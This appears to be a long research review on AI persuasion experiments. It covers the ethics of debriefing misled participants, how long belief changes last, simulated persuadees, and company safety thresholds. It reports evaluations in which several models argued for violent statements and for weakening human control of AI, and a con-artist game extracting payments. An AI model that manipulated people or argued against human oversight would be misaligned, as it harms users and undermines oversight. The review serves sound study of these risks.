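Asking people only about false claims cannot show whether a briefing about misinformation improves their judgement, because people who simply became sceptical of everything would also rate those claims lower. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) acknowledges this limit in one of its own tests, in which 100 simulated people rated 2,000 false claims. Every briefing reduced belief in the claims, but the test could not show whether judgement had improved.

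A better test would include some conspiracies that really happened, such as the Watergate cover-up. If a debriefing lowered belief in only the false conspiracies, people would have become better at telling true from false. If belief in the real ones fell too, the debriefing would have corrected some false beliefs but also made people doubt true ones.

Talking to the chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory also raised participants' belief in other conspiracy theories and their trust in AI. The third rating in the published procedure covered only the theory the participant had chosen, so it does not show whether the correction reversed these changes.

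### What a careful debriefing includes

The evidence is strongest for making debriefings specific. Greene and Murphy conclude from earlier research that a general debriefing is usually not enough, and report that fewer than a quarter of misinformation papers over a recent six-year period described a specific one. An ethics board therefore learns very little from a consent form that promises "a full debriefing". It would learn more from the debriefing text or, if an AI will write the corrections, from the AI's instructions and some sample conversations.

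Replacing a false explanation with a true one should also help, as should a sentence or two warning people that a claim may still feel true after they learn it is false. Ross and colleagues' results suggest that this warning can make an otherwise ineffective debriefing work, but it cannot replace a plain statement of what was false. In a study by Oeberst and colleagues that Greene and colleagues describe, researchers used heavy suggestion to implant false childhood memories, then taught people in general terms how such memories arise. The share who reported a false memory fell from 56 to 23 per cent, but about 60 per cent still accepted that the event had happened.

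Tone also matters, because people can feel humiliated when they learn they were fooled. Greene and colleagues' interviewers went slowly, first let participants guess which event was false, and made clear that the researchers, not the participant's mother, had invented it. They then asked for consent again, and nobody withdrew. Three days later, a researcher the participants had not met sent the follow-up survey, so that they would feel less need to please a friendly interviewer.

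An AI can tailor a correction to each conversation, which would be slow and expensive for people to do with hundreds of participants. But it can also miss a false claim or introduce a new one, so someone should check a sample of the transcripts. The sample should include conversations in which true statements misled people, because those are harder to correct.

Debriefing can't help participants who drop out before it. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues on correcting false beliefs, more than 40 per cent of participants dropped out. If people left a study of false persuasion at a similar rate, some would leave just after reading the chatbot's claims. Researchers can send the correction through the survey company to everyone who started the conversation, but they can't make anyone open it.

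## What debriefing prevents researchers from measuring

When a corrective debriefing works, it removes the new belief, so researchers cannot measure how long that belief would have lasted. Costello and colleagues raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points in their first experiment, then corrected all the participants they had misled before those participants left. The researchers therefore could not see whether the new belief would have faded in a day or lasted a year.

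### Why a later follow-up would not settle it

Researchers could contact the same people a month later and ask them to rate the theory again. They would find roughly this:

belief after a month = starting belief + surviving part of the persuasion − surviving part of the correction

Researchers would know the starting belief, but they could not tell from one new rating how much of the persuasion and how much of the correction remained. In the first experiment, the persuasion moved belief by 13.6 points and the correction moved it 19.2 points the other way. If people were later about 3 points below where they had started, each row of this table would explain that result equally well.

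| Surviving persuasion | Surviving correction | Belief compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% (3.1 points) | About −3 |
| 40% (5.4 points) | 44% (8.4 points) | About −3 |
| 80% (10.9 points) | 72% (13.8 points) | About −3 |

The middle row is hypothetical but plausible, because about 40 per cent of an AI's effect on political opinions has lasted a month. If it were right, people who were never corrected would still be 5.4 points more convinced a month after a short conversation, but a study that corrects every participant immediately could not detect this.

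The follow-up would still be worth running, because it would show whether participants ended up worse off. The effects of corrections also fade. In eight panel experiments on fact-checks during the 2020 American election, with 17,629 people, 48.9 per cent of the effect on beliefs remained after a week. The original article gave 66 per cent and also reported a detectable effect after more than two weeks, but *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdrew the second claim.

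Participants who leave the study less convinced than when they arrived may not stay that way. If an AI's correction faded as fast as those fact-checks, 9.4 of its 19.2 points would remain after a week. Participants would then be more convinced than at the start if more than 69 per cent of the initial persuasion also remained.

### What a delayed correction would cost

To separate the two surviving parts, researchers could randomly assign people to three groups:

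- people who hear the case for a theory and get the correction at once
- people who hear the same case and get the correction a month later, after rating the theory again
- people who talk to the chatbot about something unrelated

After a month, researchers could measure how much of the persuasion lasted by comparing the uncorrected people with those who heard no persuasion. Comparing the uncorrected people with the corrected people would show how much of the correction's effect remained. Researchers would need the no-persuasion group because the news alone might change people's views over a month.

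The people who wait for their correction bear nearly all the burden. If the follow-up ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 210 people in each group would have to return to give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5.4-point difference. If five in six returned, the researchers would have to mislead about 250 people for a month, and about 40 of them would never come back for the correction. At the 41 per cent completion rate of Greene and Murphy's one-week follow-up, they would have to mislead more than 500 people and would lose touch with about 300. They could email the correction to everyone who didn't return, but many would not read it.

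During that month, participants might repeat the theory to friends, act on it, or look for more evidence and find a community of believers. A correction that rebutted only the chatbot's claims might then come too late.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code can permit researchers to delay debriefing for a month, but they would also have to persuade an ethics board that the risk is minimal. They can argue this most easily if they expect the false belief to disappear within days, but then they would probably learn little from waiting a month. If they have good reason to expect the belief to last, they are asking the board to let them leave participants misled for that month.

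A more modest design might get approval. Researchers could start with a delay of one day and lengthen it only if nobody had acted on the claim or passed it on. They could also use falsehoods with no practical consequences, such as Clayton and colleagues' myth about flushing toilets. The results would show how long a trivial false belief lasts, but researchers may learn little from them about a belief that vaccines are dangerous.

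### How long other kinds of persuasion last

Researchers can more easily measure how long persuasion lasts when the AI argues for something accurate or for one side of a political dispute, because they have no falsehood to correct. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with each participant against a conspiracy theory they believed. In the first experiment, this conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did. Ratings ten days and two months later did not differ significantly from those given straight after the conversation. At two months, the confidence interval ruled out a change of much more than 2 points. The effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that the 14 per cent who did not complete the follow-up had returned to their original belief.

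The journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about this study in 2026. Meagan Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset contained extra rows from a code-merging error and that the screening criteria in the article did not match those in the analysis. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The accompanying abstract still reports a reduction of about 20 per cent that remained two months later. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Retraction Watch for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. There is less evidence on how long the effect lasts than on the immediate effect, because only the first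 experiment had follow-ups.

Not every correction by an AI has lasted so well. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compares a conversation with an AI tutor to a textbook-style correction. The AI did better at first, but much of its advantage had disappeared two months later. Both groups still held more accurate beliefs than a control group.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on theories that were only days old, one run after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to an AI lowered participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points, compared with debating whether cats or dogs make better companions.

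The follow-ups one to two months later covered different events, so they do not show how long those 7 points lasted. After a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked with the AI about the first were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden. But the conversation about Kirk did not detectably reduce suspicions about a later church shooting. It lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but after the researchers adjusted for who had returned, the drop was 2.3 points and not statistically significant.

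Political opinions seem to revert faster. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on British adults' policy views remained after a month. They had debriefed everyone after the first session. If learning the study's purpose weakened the persuasion, they would have counted that loss as ordinary fading.

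The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared AI with expert human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants about the same policies again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, although the researchers had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster because its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of objections.

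| Study | What the AI argued for | Time since conversation | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Accurate view of a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One side of a policy dispute | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Velez and colleagues, social media trial | Benefits of social media | 3 weeks | About 59% |
| Velez and colleagues, social media trial | Benefits of social media | About 9 weeks | About 18%, not distinguishable from zero |
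| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One side of a policy dispute | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | A conspiracy theory, nearly always false | Not measured | Unknown |

### Whether false beliefs would last as long

If the 13.6-point rise in conspiracy belief faded as the changes in policy opinions did, between 4.9 and 5.7 points would remain after a month. If it lasted as the debunking effect did in the 2024 study, nearly all of it would remain after two months.

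The 2024 study may not be a better guide to how long a belief lasts after a chatbot talks someone into a conspiracy theory, although it also concerned a conspiracy theory of the participant's choosing, which the AI addressed with evidence tailored to that person's reasons. Debunking mostly moves people toward what newspapers, teachers and most of their acquaintances already say, and those sources may help keep the new belief in place. A person who has been talked into a conspiracy theory will keep hearing the ordinary explanation, though the belief might last longer if their friends already share it.

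People can also check what they hear, for example by searching for an engineering report the AI cited. They can find the report if it is real and should find nothing if the AI invented it. Checking would make false beliefs fade faster, but only among people who do it.

Participants do not seem to notice falsehoods during the conversation. In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A false belief may therefore at first feel as well founded as a true one, and may last until something contradicts it.

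By this reasoning, how long a false belief lasts should depend on how likely the person is to encounter evidence against it. A voter might believe a false polling date only until they see an official notice, though one day could be long enough to make them miss the vote. Someone who believes in a secret plot may never see decisive evidence against it. The existing follow-ups can't confirm this, because none tracked belief in a falsehood that a chatbot had promoted and nobody had corrected.

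### Falsehoods repeated over weeks

Someone who uses a biased chatbot may hear the same falsehood many times, and how much the effect builds up depends on how much of it survives between conversations. Suppose that each conversation adds 13.6 points and that a share *s* of the accumulated rise survives until the next one. After many conversations, the rise measured just after each one would settle at:

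rise = 13.6 / (1 − *s*)

The rise settles at about 23 points if 40 per cent survives, and at about 45 if 70 per cent survives, which is enough to take the average participant from 55 to the top of the scale. These figures are probably too high, because later conversations may add less than the first. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, people who had a greater number of persuasive conversations with the assistant did not clearly change their minds more.

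Researchers cannot properly test the effect of repeated conversations if they correct participants after every session, because participants would start the next one having just learned that the chatbot lied. If researchers save the correction for the end of the study, participants stay misled between sessions and could become more convinced each week, so the harm might grow.

Longer studies are practical when the aim is to inform people. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that helped them tell real from fake, and then judged new items without help. The researchers could leave two weeks between sessions because they had no reason to expect participants to leave misinformed.

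*Talk2AI* (2026) describes a larger project in which participants discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same AI model over four weeks. The researchers recorded how persuasive people found each session. A team could use the same schedule to have a chatbot promote a false health claim, but it would have to justify leaving people with false medical beliefs for up to a month. No published experiment appears to have had a chatbot promote a serious falsehood to the same people for weeks before correcting them.

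### Whether debriefed participants become suspicious

Debriefing may also affect experiments that participants join later. Online panels reuse the same people, and someone who has learned that one research chatbot gave false information may doubt the next. If so, later studies would underestimate how persuasive AI is to people who have never been debriefed. Many experimental economists refuse to deceive participants partly because they fear this kind of suspicion.

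In their review *Deception in Experiments*, Ralph Hertwig and Andreas Ortmann concluded that being deceived can make participants suspicious, and that suspicion can change how they behave, for example by making them conform less in studies of group pressure. Greene and Murphy's readers were wary a week after their debriefing, which is consistent with this conclusion.

*The importance of being honest?* (Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch, 2020) is more reassuring. It found little evidence that participants' past experience of deception or current suspicion distorted the results of common social experiments, including economic games. But splitting money with a stranger is quite unlike judging a chatbot's claims, and learning in a debriefing that an AI deceived them gives people a specific reason to distrust the next one.

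Even a strong effect on individuals might hardly change a study's average. If a tenth of a sample had been through such a debriefing and moved only half as far as everyone else, a true effect of 13.6 points would appear as 12.9. The error would grow if many more persuasion studies drew on the same panels. Researchers could estimate the error by asking participants, after the final rating, whether they had ever been told in an earlier study that an AI had misled them, and comparing those who say yes with the rest. This comparison would be imperfect because people who join many studies may differ in other ways. Researchers could test the effect of debriefing more cleanly by randomly assigning people to a study with a corrective debriefing or to one without deception, then inviting both groups to an apparently unrelated persuasion experiment a few weeks later.

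## Substitutes for experiments that cannot be run on people

No ethics board is likely to let a chatbot try to recruit study volunteers into a terrorist group, even with a thorough correction afterwards. Researchers instead test whether a model would make the attempt, have a second model play the person being persuaded, or ask raters to judge arguments written for old online debates. They also study what happens when campaigns and propagandists use AI on the public. None of these methods measures how much a harmful message would persuade a randomly chosen person, so estimating that effect from their results requires a further assumption.

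### Testing whether a model will try

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), a test that needs no human participants. It uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, arguments for weakening human control of AI, and statements that almost everyone would call harmful. The statements in the last category encourage physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, torture or the sexual abuse of minors.

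For each statement, the researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a user to believe it. GPT-4o normally plays the user, whose belief starts between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. Another model classifies whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt to persuade, and a separate model identifies refusals. The main result is how often the model under test attempts to persuade in the first round, regardless of whether the simulated user's belief changes.

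Three researchers checked the scoring by labelling a sample of messages themselves. Their majority label matched the scoring model's in 84 per cent of cases overall and 77 per cent in the most harmful category. They deliberately included many unusual cases and left out refusals, so agreement on typical conversations is probably higher. The scoring model was much worse at judging how hard a persuader was trying. Its score on a 100-point scale was right about 2 per cent of the time, so the test cannot distinguish a half-hearted argument from a forceful one.

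GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 most harmful statements, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. When other models served as scorer and persuadee, its attempt rate ranged from 56 to 74 per cent. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a post by FAR.AI, reports that attempts fell sharply in newer versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude after the team disclosed its results to the developers.

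The improvement did not last at Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request in the tests reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, gives results in *APE* from a separate run on three older models in March 2026. The table shows first-round attempt rates for the most harmful statements.

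| Model | Source | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Kowal and colleagues, 2025 | 59% |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | Kowal and colleagues, 2025 | 93–100%, depending on the topic |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kowal and colleagues, 2026 | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Kowal and colleagues, 2026 | About 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | Kowal and colleagues, 2026 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kowal and colleagues, 2026 | Near zero |
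| GPT-4.1 | Inspect Evals | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Inspect Evals | 3% |
| o4-mini | Inspect Evals | 0% |

The scores depend on settings as well as on the model. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90 to about 25 per cent when the researchers let it reason for longer before answering. It fell to 75 per cent when they instead removed two sentences from the instructions, one describing the exercise as research and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

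A model that scores low in the most harmful category is not necessarily cautious in others. GPT-4.1 argued for 98 per cent of the statements about weakening human control of AI, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 93 per cent. A model's score on conspiracy theories also does not predict what happens in a study with people. GPT-5.1 refused to argue for them only 15 to 20 per cent of the time in this test, but its successor, GPT-5.2, argued for the theory in about a fifth of the relevant conversations with human participants. The test and the study used different models and instructions, and either could explain the gap.

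As in the conspiracy experiments, a model's willingness to attempt persuasion is separate from its skill at persuading. A high attempt rate is therefore not evidence that people would be persuaded, although a very low rate is reassuring about a particular model used in a particular way.

Even low rates should be interpreted cautiously, because a determined user can ask again. If Claude Sonnet 4's 3 per cent were an independent chance on each try, someone who sent the same request 50 times would have a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one attempt at persuasion. But the 3 per cent might mean that the model always argues for three of the statements and never for the other 97. Users can also switch models. Begmuratov (2026), in *Reproducing FAR.AI’s study on LLMs*, found that four models that anyone can download attempted persuasion on 85 to 100 per cent of the conspiracy statements.

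Akbulut and colleagues suggested that if a model's manipulative behaviour closely predicted its effect on people, developers could use that behaviour as a warning sign before releasing the model. But in their own experiments, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. They still consider attempts worth preventing, because an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails.

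### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers can try to estimate a model's persuasive success without human participants by having it persuade another model, then measuring the second model's stated beliefs or its actions. OpenAI's *deep research system card*, a report on safety tests of a system that writes long reports, describes a game called MakeMePay. One model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. As the con artist, deep research got a payment in 36 per cent of conversations. The test puts nobody's money at risk, but GPT-4o's willingness to hand over imaginary money may be a poor predictor of whether people would hand over real money.

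In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) checked simulated persuadees against real ones. They collected 255 conversations between Americans and GPT-5 about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants generally rated their belief at the start, after each of the AI's messages, and at the end. About half of the participants whose ratings the researchers traced barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted partly back.

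The researchers then had language models play the participants. In some conversations GPT-5 gave arguments, and in others a "naive" persuader just repeated that the claim was true or false. The ordinary simulated participants changed their beliefs more in response to repetition than to arguments, by an average of about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments left a simulated belief at 0.03, while repetition took it to 0.92.

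When Moore and colleagues ranked five recent models and the naive persuader, the naive persuader came second with the ordinary simulated persuadee and first with a version that had also received a map of related beliefs. A developer who used such a simulation to compare models might wrongly conclude that repeating a claim works better than arguing for it.

Moore and colleagues built an alternative using a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which evidence about one changes the probability of others. For example, if someone becomes more convinced that short videos damage attention, the network also raises their belief that social media makes people stupid. This version's beliefs changed less in response to bare assertions than to GPT-5's arguments, and the naive persuader ranked last when tested on it. A language model judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for how humanlike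 they were, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for the ordinary version.

A simulator that converses like a person does not necessarily predict accurately. The researchers gave each simulator the starting beliefs of real participants and compared the results with those of similar people. The average error was almost the same for the Bayesian network (0.143) and the ordinary version (0.145). People would probably resist the naive persuader, but the researchers tested it only on simulators.

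Harmful topics create a further difficulty because developers train their models to reject terrorism and abuse. A model playing a lonely teenager may resist an extremist recruiter because of that training. Removing its safeguards would not solve the problem, since a model that agrees to everything is also unlike a lonely teenager. APE avoids this problem by leaving the simulated user's beliefs out of the score.

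### Predicting how far real people moved

Researchers also use language models to predict how a conversation changed a real person's belief. Shen and colleagues tested this with 1,035 British and American participants who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with their data. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had a hidden aim, whether that aim was harmful or beneficial, and whether the chatbot used personal information about the participant. A harmful aim might be to make someone dependent on the chatbot or promote risky investments. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

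Four models then predicted the second rating from each transcript and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adding the participant's demographic details and personality scores made little difference.

That correlation is of limited use for predicting an individual's response. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 14.3 points, and the other models' by 15.6 to 16.6. People's ratings moved up or down by an average of nearly 16 points, so predicting no change for everyone would have been about as accurate as three of the four models. The models predicted the group's average change more accurately, to within 3 points.

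Shen and colleagues also tried methods that other researchers had designed to detect lies, manipulative tactics and unethical persuasion in text. Eight of the nine scores had no detectable relationship with how much beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Such methods may flag manipulative transcripts that did not change the reader's beliefs and miss gentle steering that did.

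Even if a future model predicted these everyday conversations almost perfectly, that would not validate its predictions about recruitment to a terrorist group. Many people have no firm view on investing, so a chatbot can move a large share of them a little, whereas almost everyone firmly rejects terrorism and the danger comes from the few who might not. If a chatbot talked to 100,000 people and took ten of them from complete rejection to complete support, average support would rise by only 0.01 points on a 100-point scale. A model could therefore predict the average almost exactly without predicting any of those ten changes.

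Prediction models may also have learned from published persuasion studies, but nearly all of these concern permitted topics, so the models have no comparable results to learn from on forbidden ones. Even within Shen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy varied between conditions. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54 when a personalised chatbot had a harmful aim, but no model exceeded 0.34 when the chatbot's aim was beneficial.

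Researchers could test how well predictions carry over to new topics by developing a prediction method on policy disputes and then applying it to the existing conspiracy experiments. If its accuracy fell sharply, they would have good reason to distrust it on more harmful topics. If its accuracy held up, they would have somewhat more reason to trust it but would still be guessing about people and topics unlike any in the data.

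### Judging replies to old debates

In early 2025, OpenAI tested its models on old discussions from r/ChangeMyView, the forum where the Zurich researchers ran their secret experiment. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters read a post with either a human or an AI reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The company collected 3,000 ratings. It did not post the AI replies on the forum, so forum users never saw them.

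OpenAI reported that its models performed in the "top 80–90th percentile of humans". The figure is the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. It doesn't measure how much more persuasive the AI replies are. If human replies changed the minds of one reader in 100 and AI replies two in 100, good raters might prefer the AI replies nearly every time, even though 98 per cent of the AI's readers would not change their minds.

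The raters also judged whether an argument was persuasive, while the original poster had to decide whether to give up their own opinion. Someone with no stake in the matter can admire an argument that would only annoy a committed opponent. The models may also have had an unfair advantage, since old Reddit threads are common in training data and could have included successful replies to the same posts.

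OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* lists the same test alongside one on short political messages and the games with simulated targets. By then, according to its report on deep research, OpenAI was reconsidering how to measure persuasion, because real campaigns also depend on personalising messages, distributing them widely and repeating them. The influence operations OpenAI had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, neither of which can develop in a single reply.

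*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) studies persuasion that nobody requested. It uses 40 archived posts seeking information or advice, taken from four Reddit forums, to start 6,000 simulated conversations with five AI models and 15 styles of user response. It then compares the models' persuasive techniques with those in the ten most popular human comments on each post. This method can show how often models use persuasion in ordinary advice, but not whether a person would follow that advice.

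Archives are less helpful for the most harmful topics. A forum with active moderators has few posts that invite arguments for violence, and researchers would still need people to read and rate the AI's replies. Rating the replies is probably safer than being the person they are meant to persuade, but an ethics board could reasonably worry about a rater who reads hundreds of well-written arguments for murder.

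### AI in political campaigns

Campaigns do not need an ethics board's approval to persuade voters, and in the 2026 American midterms some used AI to do it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026).

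Few voters reply. Tadepalli cites a campaign from the CBS report in which 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters responded, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Marty Santalucia, a partner in a company that sells AI texting, told NPR that the response rate was 5 to 10 per cent, but also said the company had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 messages. These figures could be consistent if each voter received several messages.

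At these rates, a texting campaign can gain few votes. Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1.7 per cent reply. If every reply led to a conversation as effective as the pro-Harris ones in the American election experiment, which raised her share of intended votes by 2.13 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 360 votes. If the conversations were that effective only for people who kept talking for an hour, it would gain between 36 and 72. Some people who reply probably support the candidate already, which would lower the number further.

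Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, a saving of between a quarter and a half. If paying human persuaders were the main expense, replacing them with software should have saved far more.

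Tadepalli similarly argues that participants in experiments have volunteered to read long messages, probably do not hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. On the internet, a persuader has to interrupt people who are doing something else and have no reason to trust it.

Tadepalli also looks for an effect on the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

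This is weak evidence even about the advertisements, because polls can be wrong for many reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will vote. If AI advertisements had won Republicans half a point, the error would have been four and a half points without them, and nobody could tell the difference from the results. Polls would also have picked up any persuasion that happened before they were taken. Advertisements made with AI also differ from conversations with it, so their failure would be weak evidence about whether those conversations persuade people.

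Winning campaigns are no easier to interpret. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that a chatbot texted voters on behalf of Chris Taylor, a candidate for the state's Supreme Court, and introduced itself as a virtual assistant. Taylor won easily, but she might have won by as much without the chatbot. To measure its effect, a campaign would have to use it to text a random selection of voters and compare them with the rest. Some campaigns may have done this privately. Companies that sell these tools told NPR that their clients do not like to talk publicly about using them, partly because they want to keep successful methods to themselves.

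### Influence operations and the limits of detection

Developers can see some covert campaigns that outsiders cannot. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that all five operations in the first report scored 2 or lower on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads. Scores that low mean that none gained traction with real audiences. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

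This is good evidence that access to a persuasive model does not guarantee an audience. But OpenAI can report only the operations it detects on its own service, and it has no records of groups that run downloaded models on their own computers. The operations in the first report also used models far weaker than those available in late 2026.

It is unclear whether successful operations escape notice more or less often than failures. A campaign that reaches millions of people attracts journalists and investigators, so the largest successes may be the easiest to find. But one conducted through private messages to a few hundred army officers could succeed without leaving any public trace.

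Fake accounts can also be easy to find even when their influence is unknown. Tadepalli mentions hundreds that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That may well be right, but nobody measured their readers' opinions. The operators may also have wanted to make the position look popular, which can influence politicians even if no reader is persuaded.

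The lack of visible influence is stronger evidence against an effect when a real effect would be more likely to be discovered. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI persuasion is already changing many people's political views. If such an effect would have a 90 per cent chance of being discovered, finding no sign of it should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the estimate should fall only to about 15 per cent.

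A ten-point swing toward one party would be hard to miss, even if its cause were disputed. A half-point shift, or a large effect on only a few thousand people, would be indistinguishable from ordinary polling error. Tadepalli's and Simon's case is therefore strongest against the idea that AI is already swaying whole electorates, and much weaker when applied to people who already give a chatbot their attention every day.

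## How safety assessments treat untested persuasion, and proposals to test more

AI companies have to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone has measured how persuasive it is in the most worrying cases, such as serious falsehoods, vulnerable users and months of contact. Google DeepMind tests manipulation on people and has set a tentative threshold for it. OpenAI acknowledges the risk but has set no threshold, and relies mostly on detecting misuse after release.

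### Google's manipulation threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its rules for models on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a severe risk if Google added no safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale.

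Google added this category in September 2025. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later presented the threshold alongside Akbulut and colleagues' study of 10,101 people.

The definition contains no number, so outsiders cannot tell how large a change in belief would count as substantial. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change considerably.

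In April 2026 the company also introduced lower "tracked" levels for models that could do significant but not severe harm. It set these levels for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. A chatbot that talked many people into modest losses might therefore not reach any level.

Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation level, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Both may be true, but corrections have worked in some experiments and failed in others, and nobody has tried them on people whom a chatbot had misled for months.

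### From a test result to an acceptable risk

In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level. Akbulut and colleagues later described the experiments behind that assessment. Under the current framework, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Researchers measure how much more often people change their views or act after talking to the chatbot than after reading one-sided cards.
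2. Google compares the evidence with an "alert threshold", which it sets to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Expert opinion can count as well as test results.
3. If the company concludes that the model has not reached the critical level, it infers that the model lacks the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm.
4. It then deems the risk acceptable for further development and release.

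The inference about severe harm is weak because the experiments involved only small, reversible stakes. Akbulut and colleagues argue that small harms are still worth measuring, since across many people they could add up to a large harm to society. That argument supports treating a strong effect as a warning, but it gives little reason to take a weak effect as reassurance about someone in a mental health crisis, or someone who has confided in a chatbot every day for a year. By deeming the risk acceptable, Google in effect assumes that such cases would not be bad enough to change its conclusion.

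Rare harms would be hard to detect even in experiments with real stakes. Suppose 3,000 people talked to a manipulative chatbot and none came to serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the same manipulation would seriously harm about 50,000 people in a population of 50 million users. An experiment that screened out vulnerable volunteers would be even less informative.

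Low-stakes tests could also exaggerate the danger, because people may be harder to manipulate when their savings are at risk than when they can lose part of a small bonus. Google might then restrict a model that could not do much damage.

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release, but repeats the full assessment for later versions only if it believes their abilities have improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. It may use automated benchmarks to confirm that an update remains below a threshold. Akbulut and colleagues consider benchmarks insufficient for measuring manipulation, because an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their mind.

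Google makes all these judgements itself, although it may consult outside experts. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement and limited external accountability.

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The 2023 trial version of its Preparedness Framework graded each risk from low to critical. For persuasion, a model would have reached the critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. No ethics board would have approved testing this directly on people.

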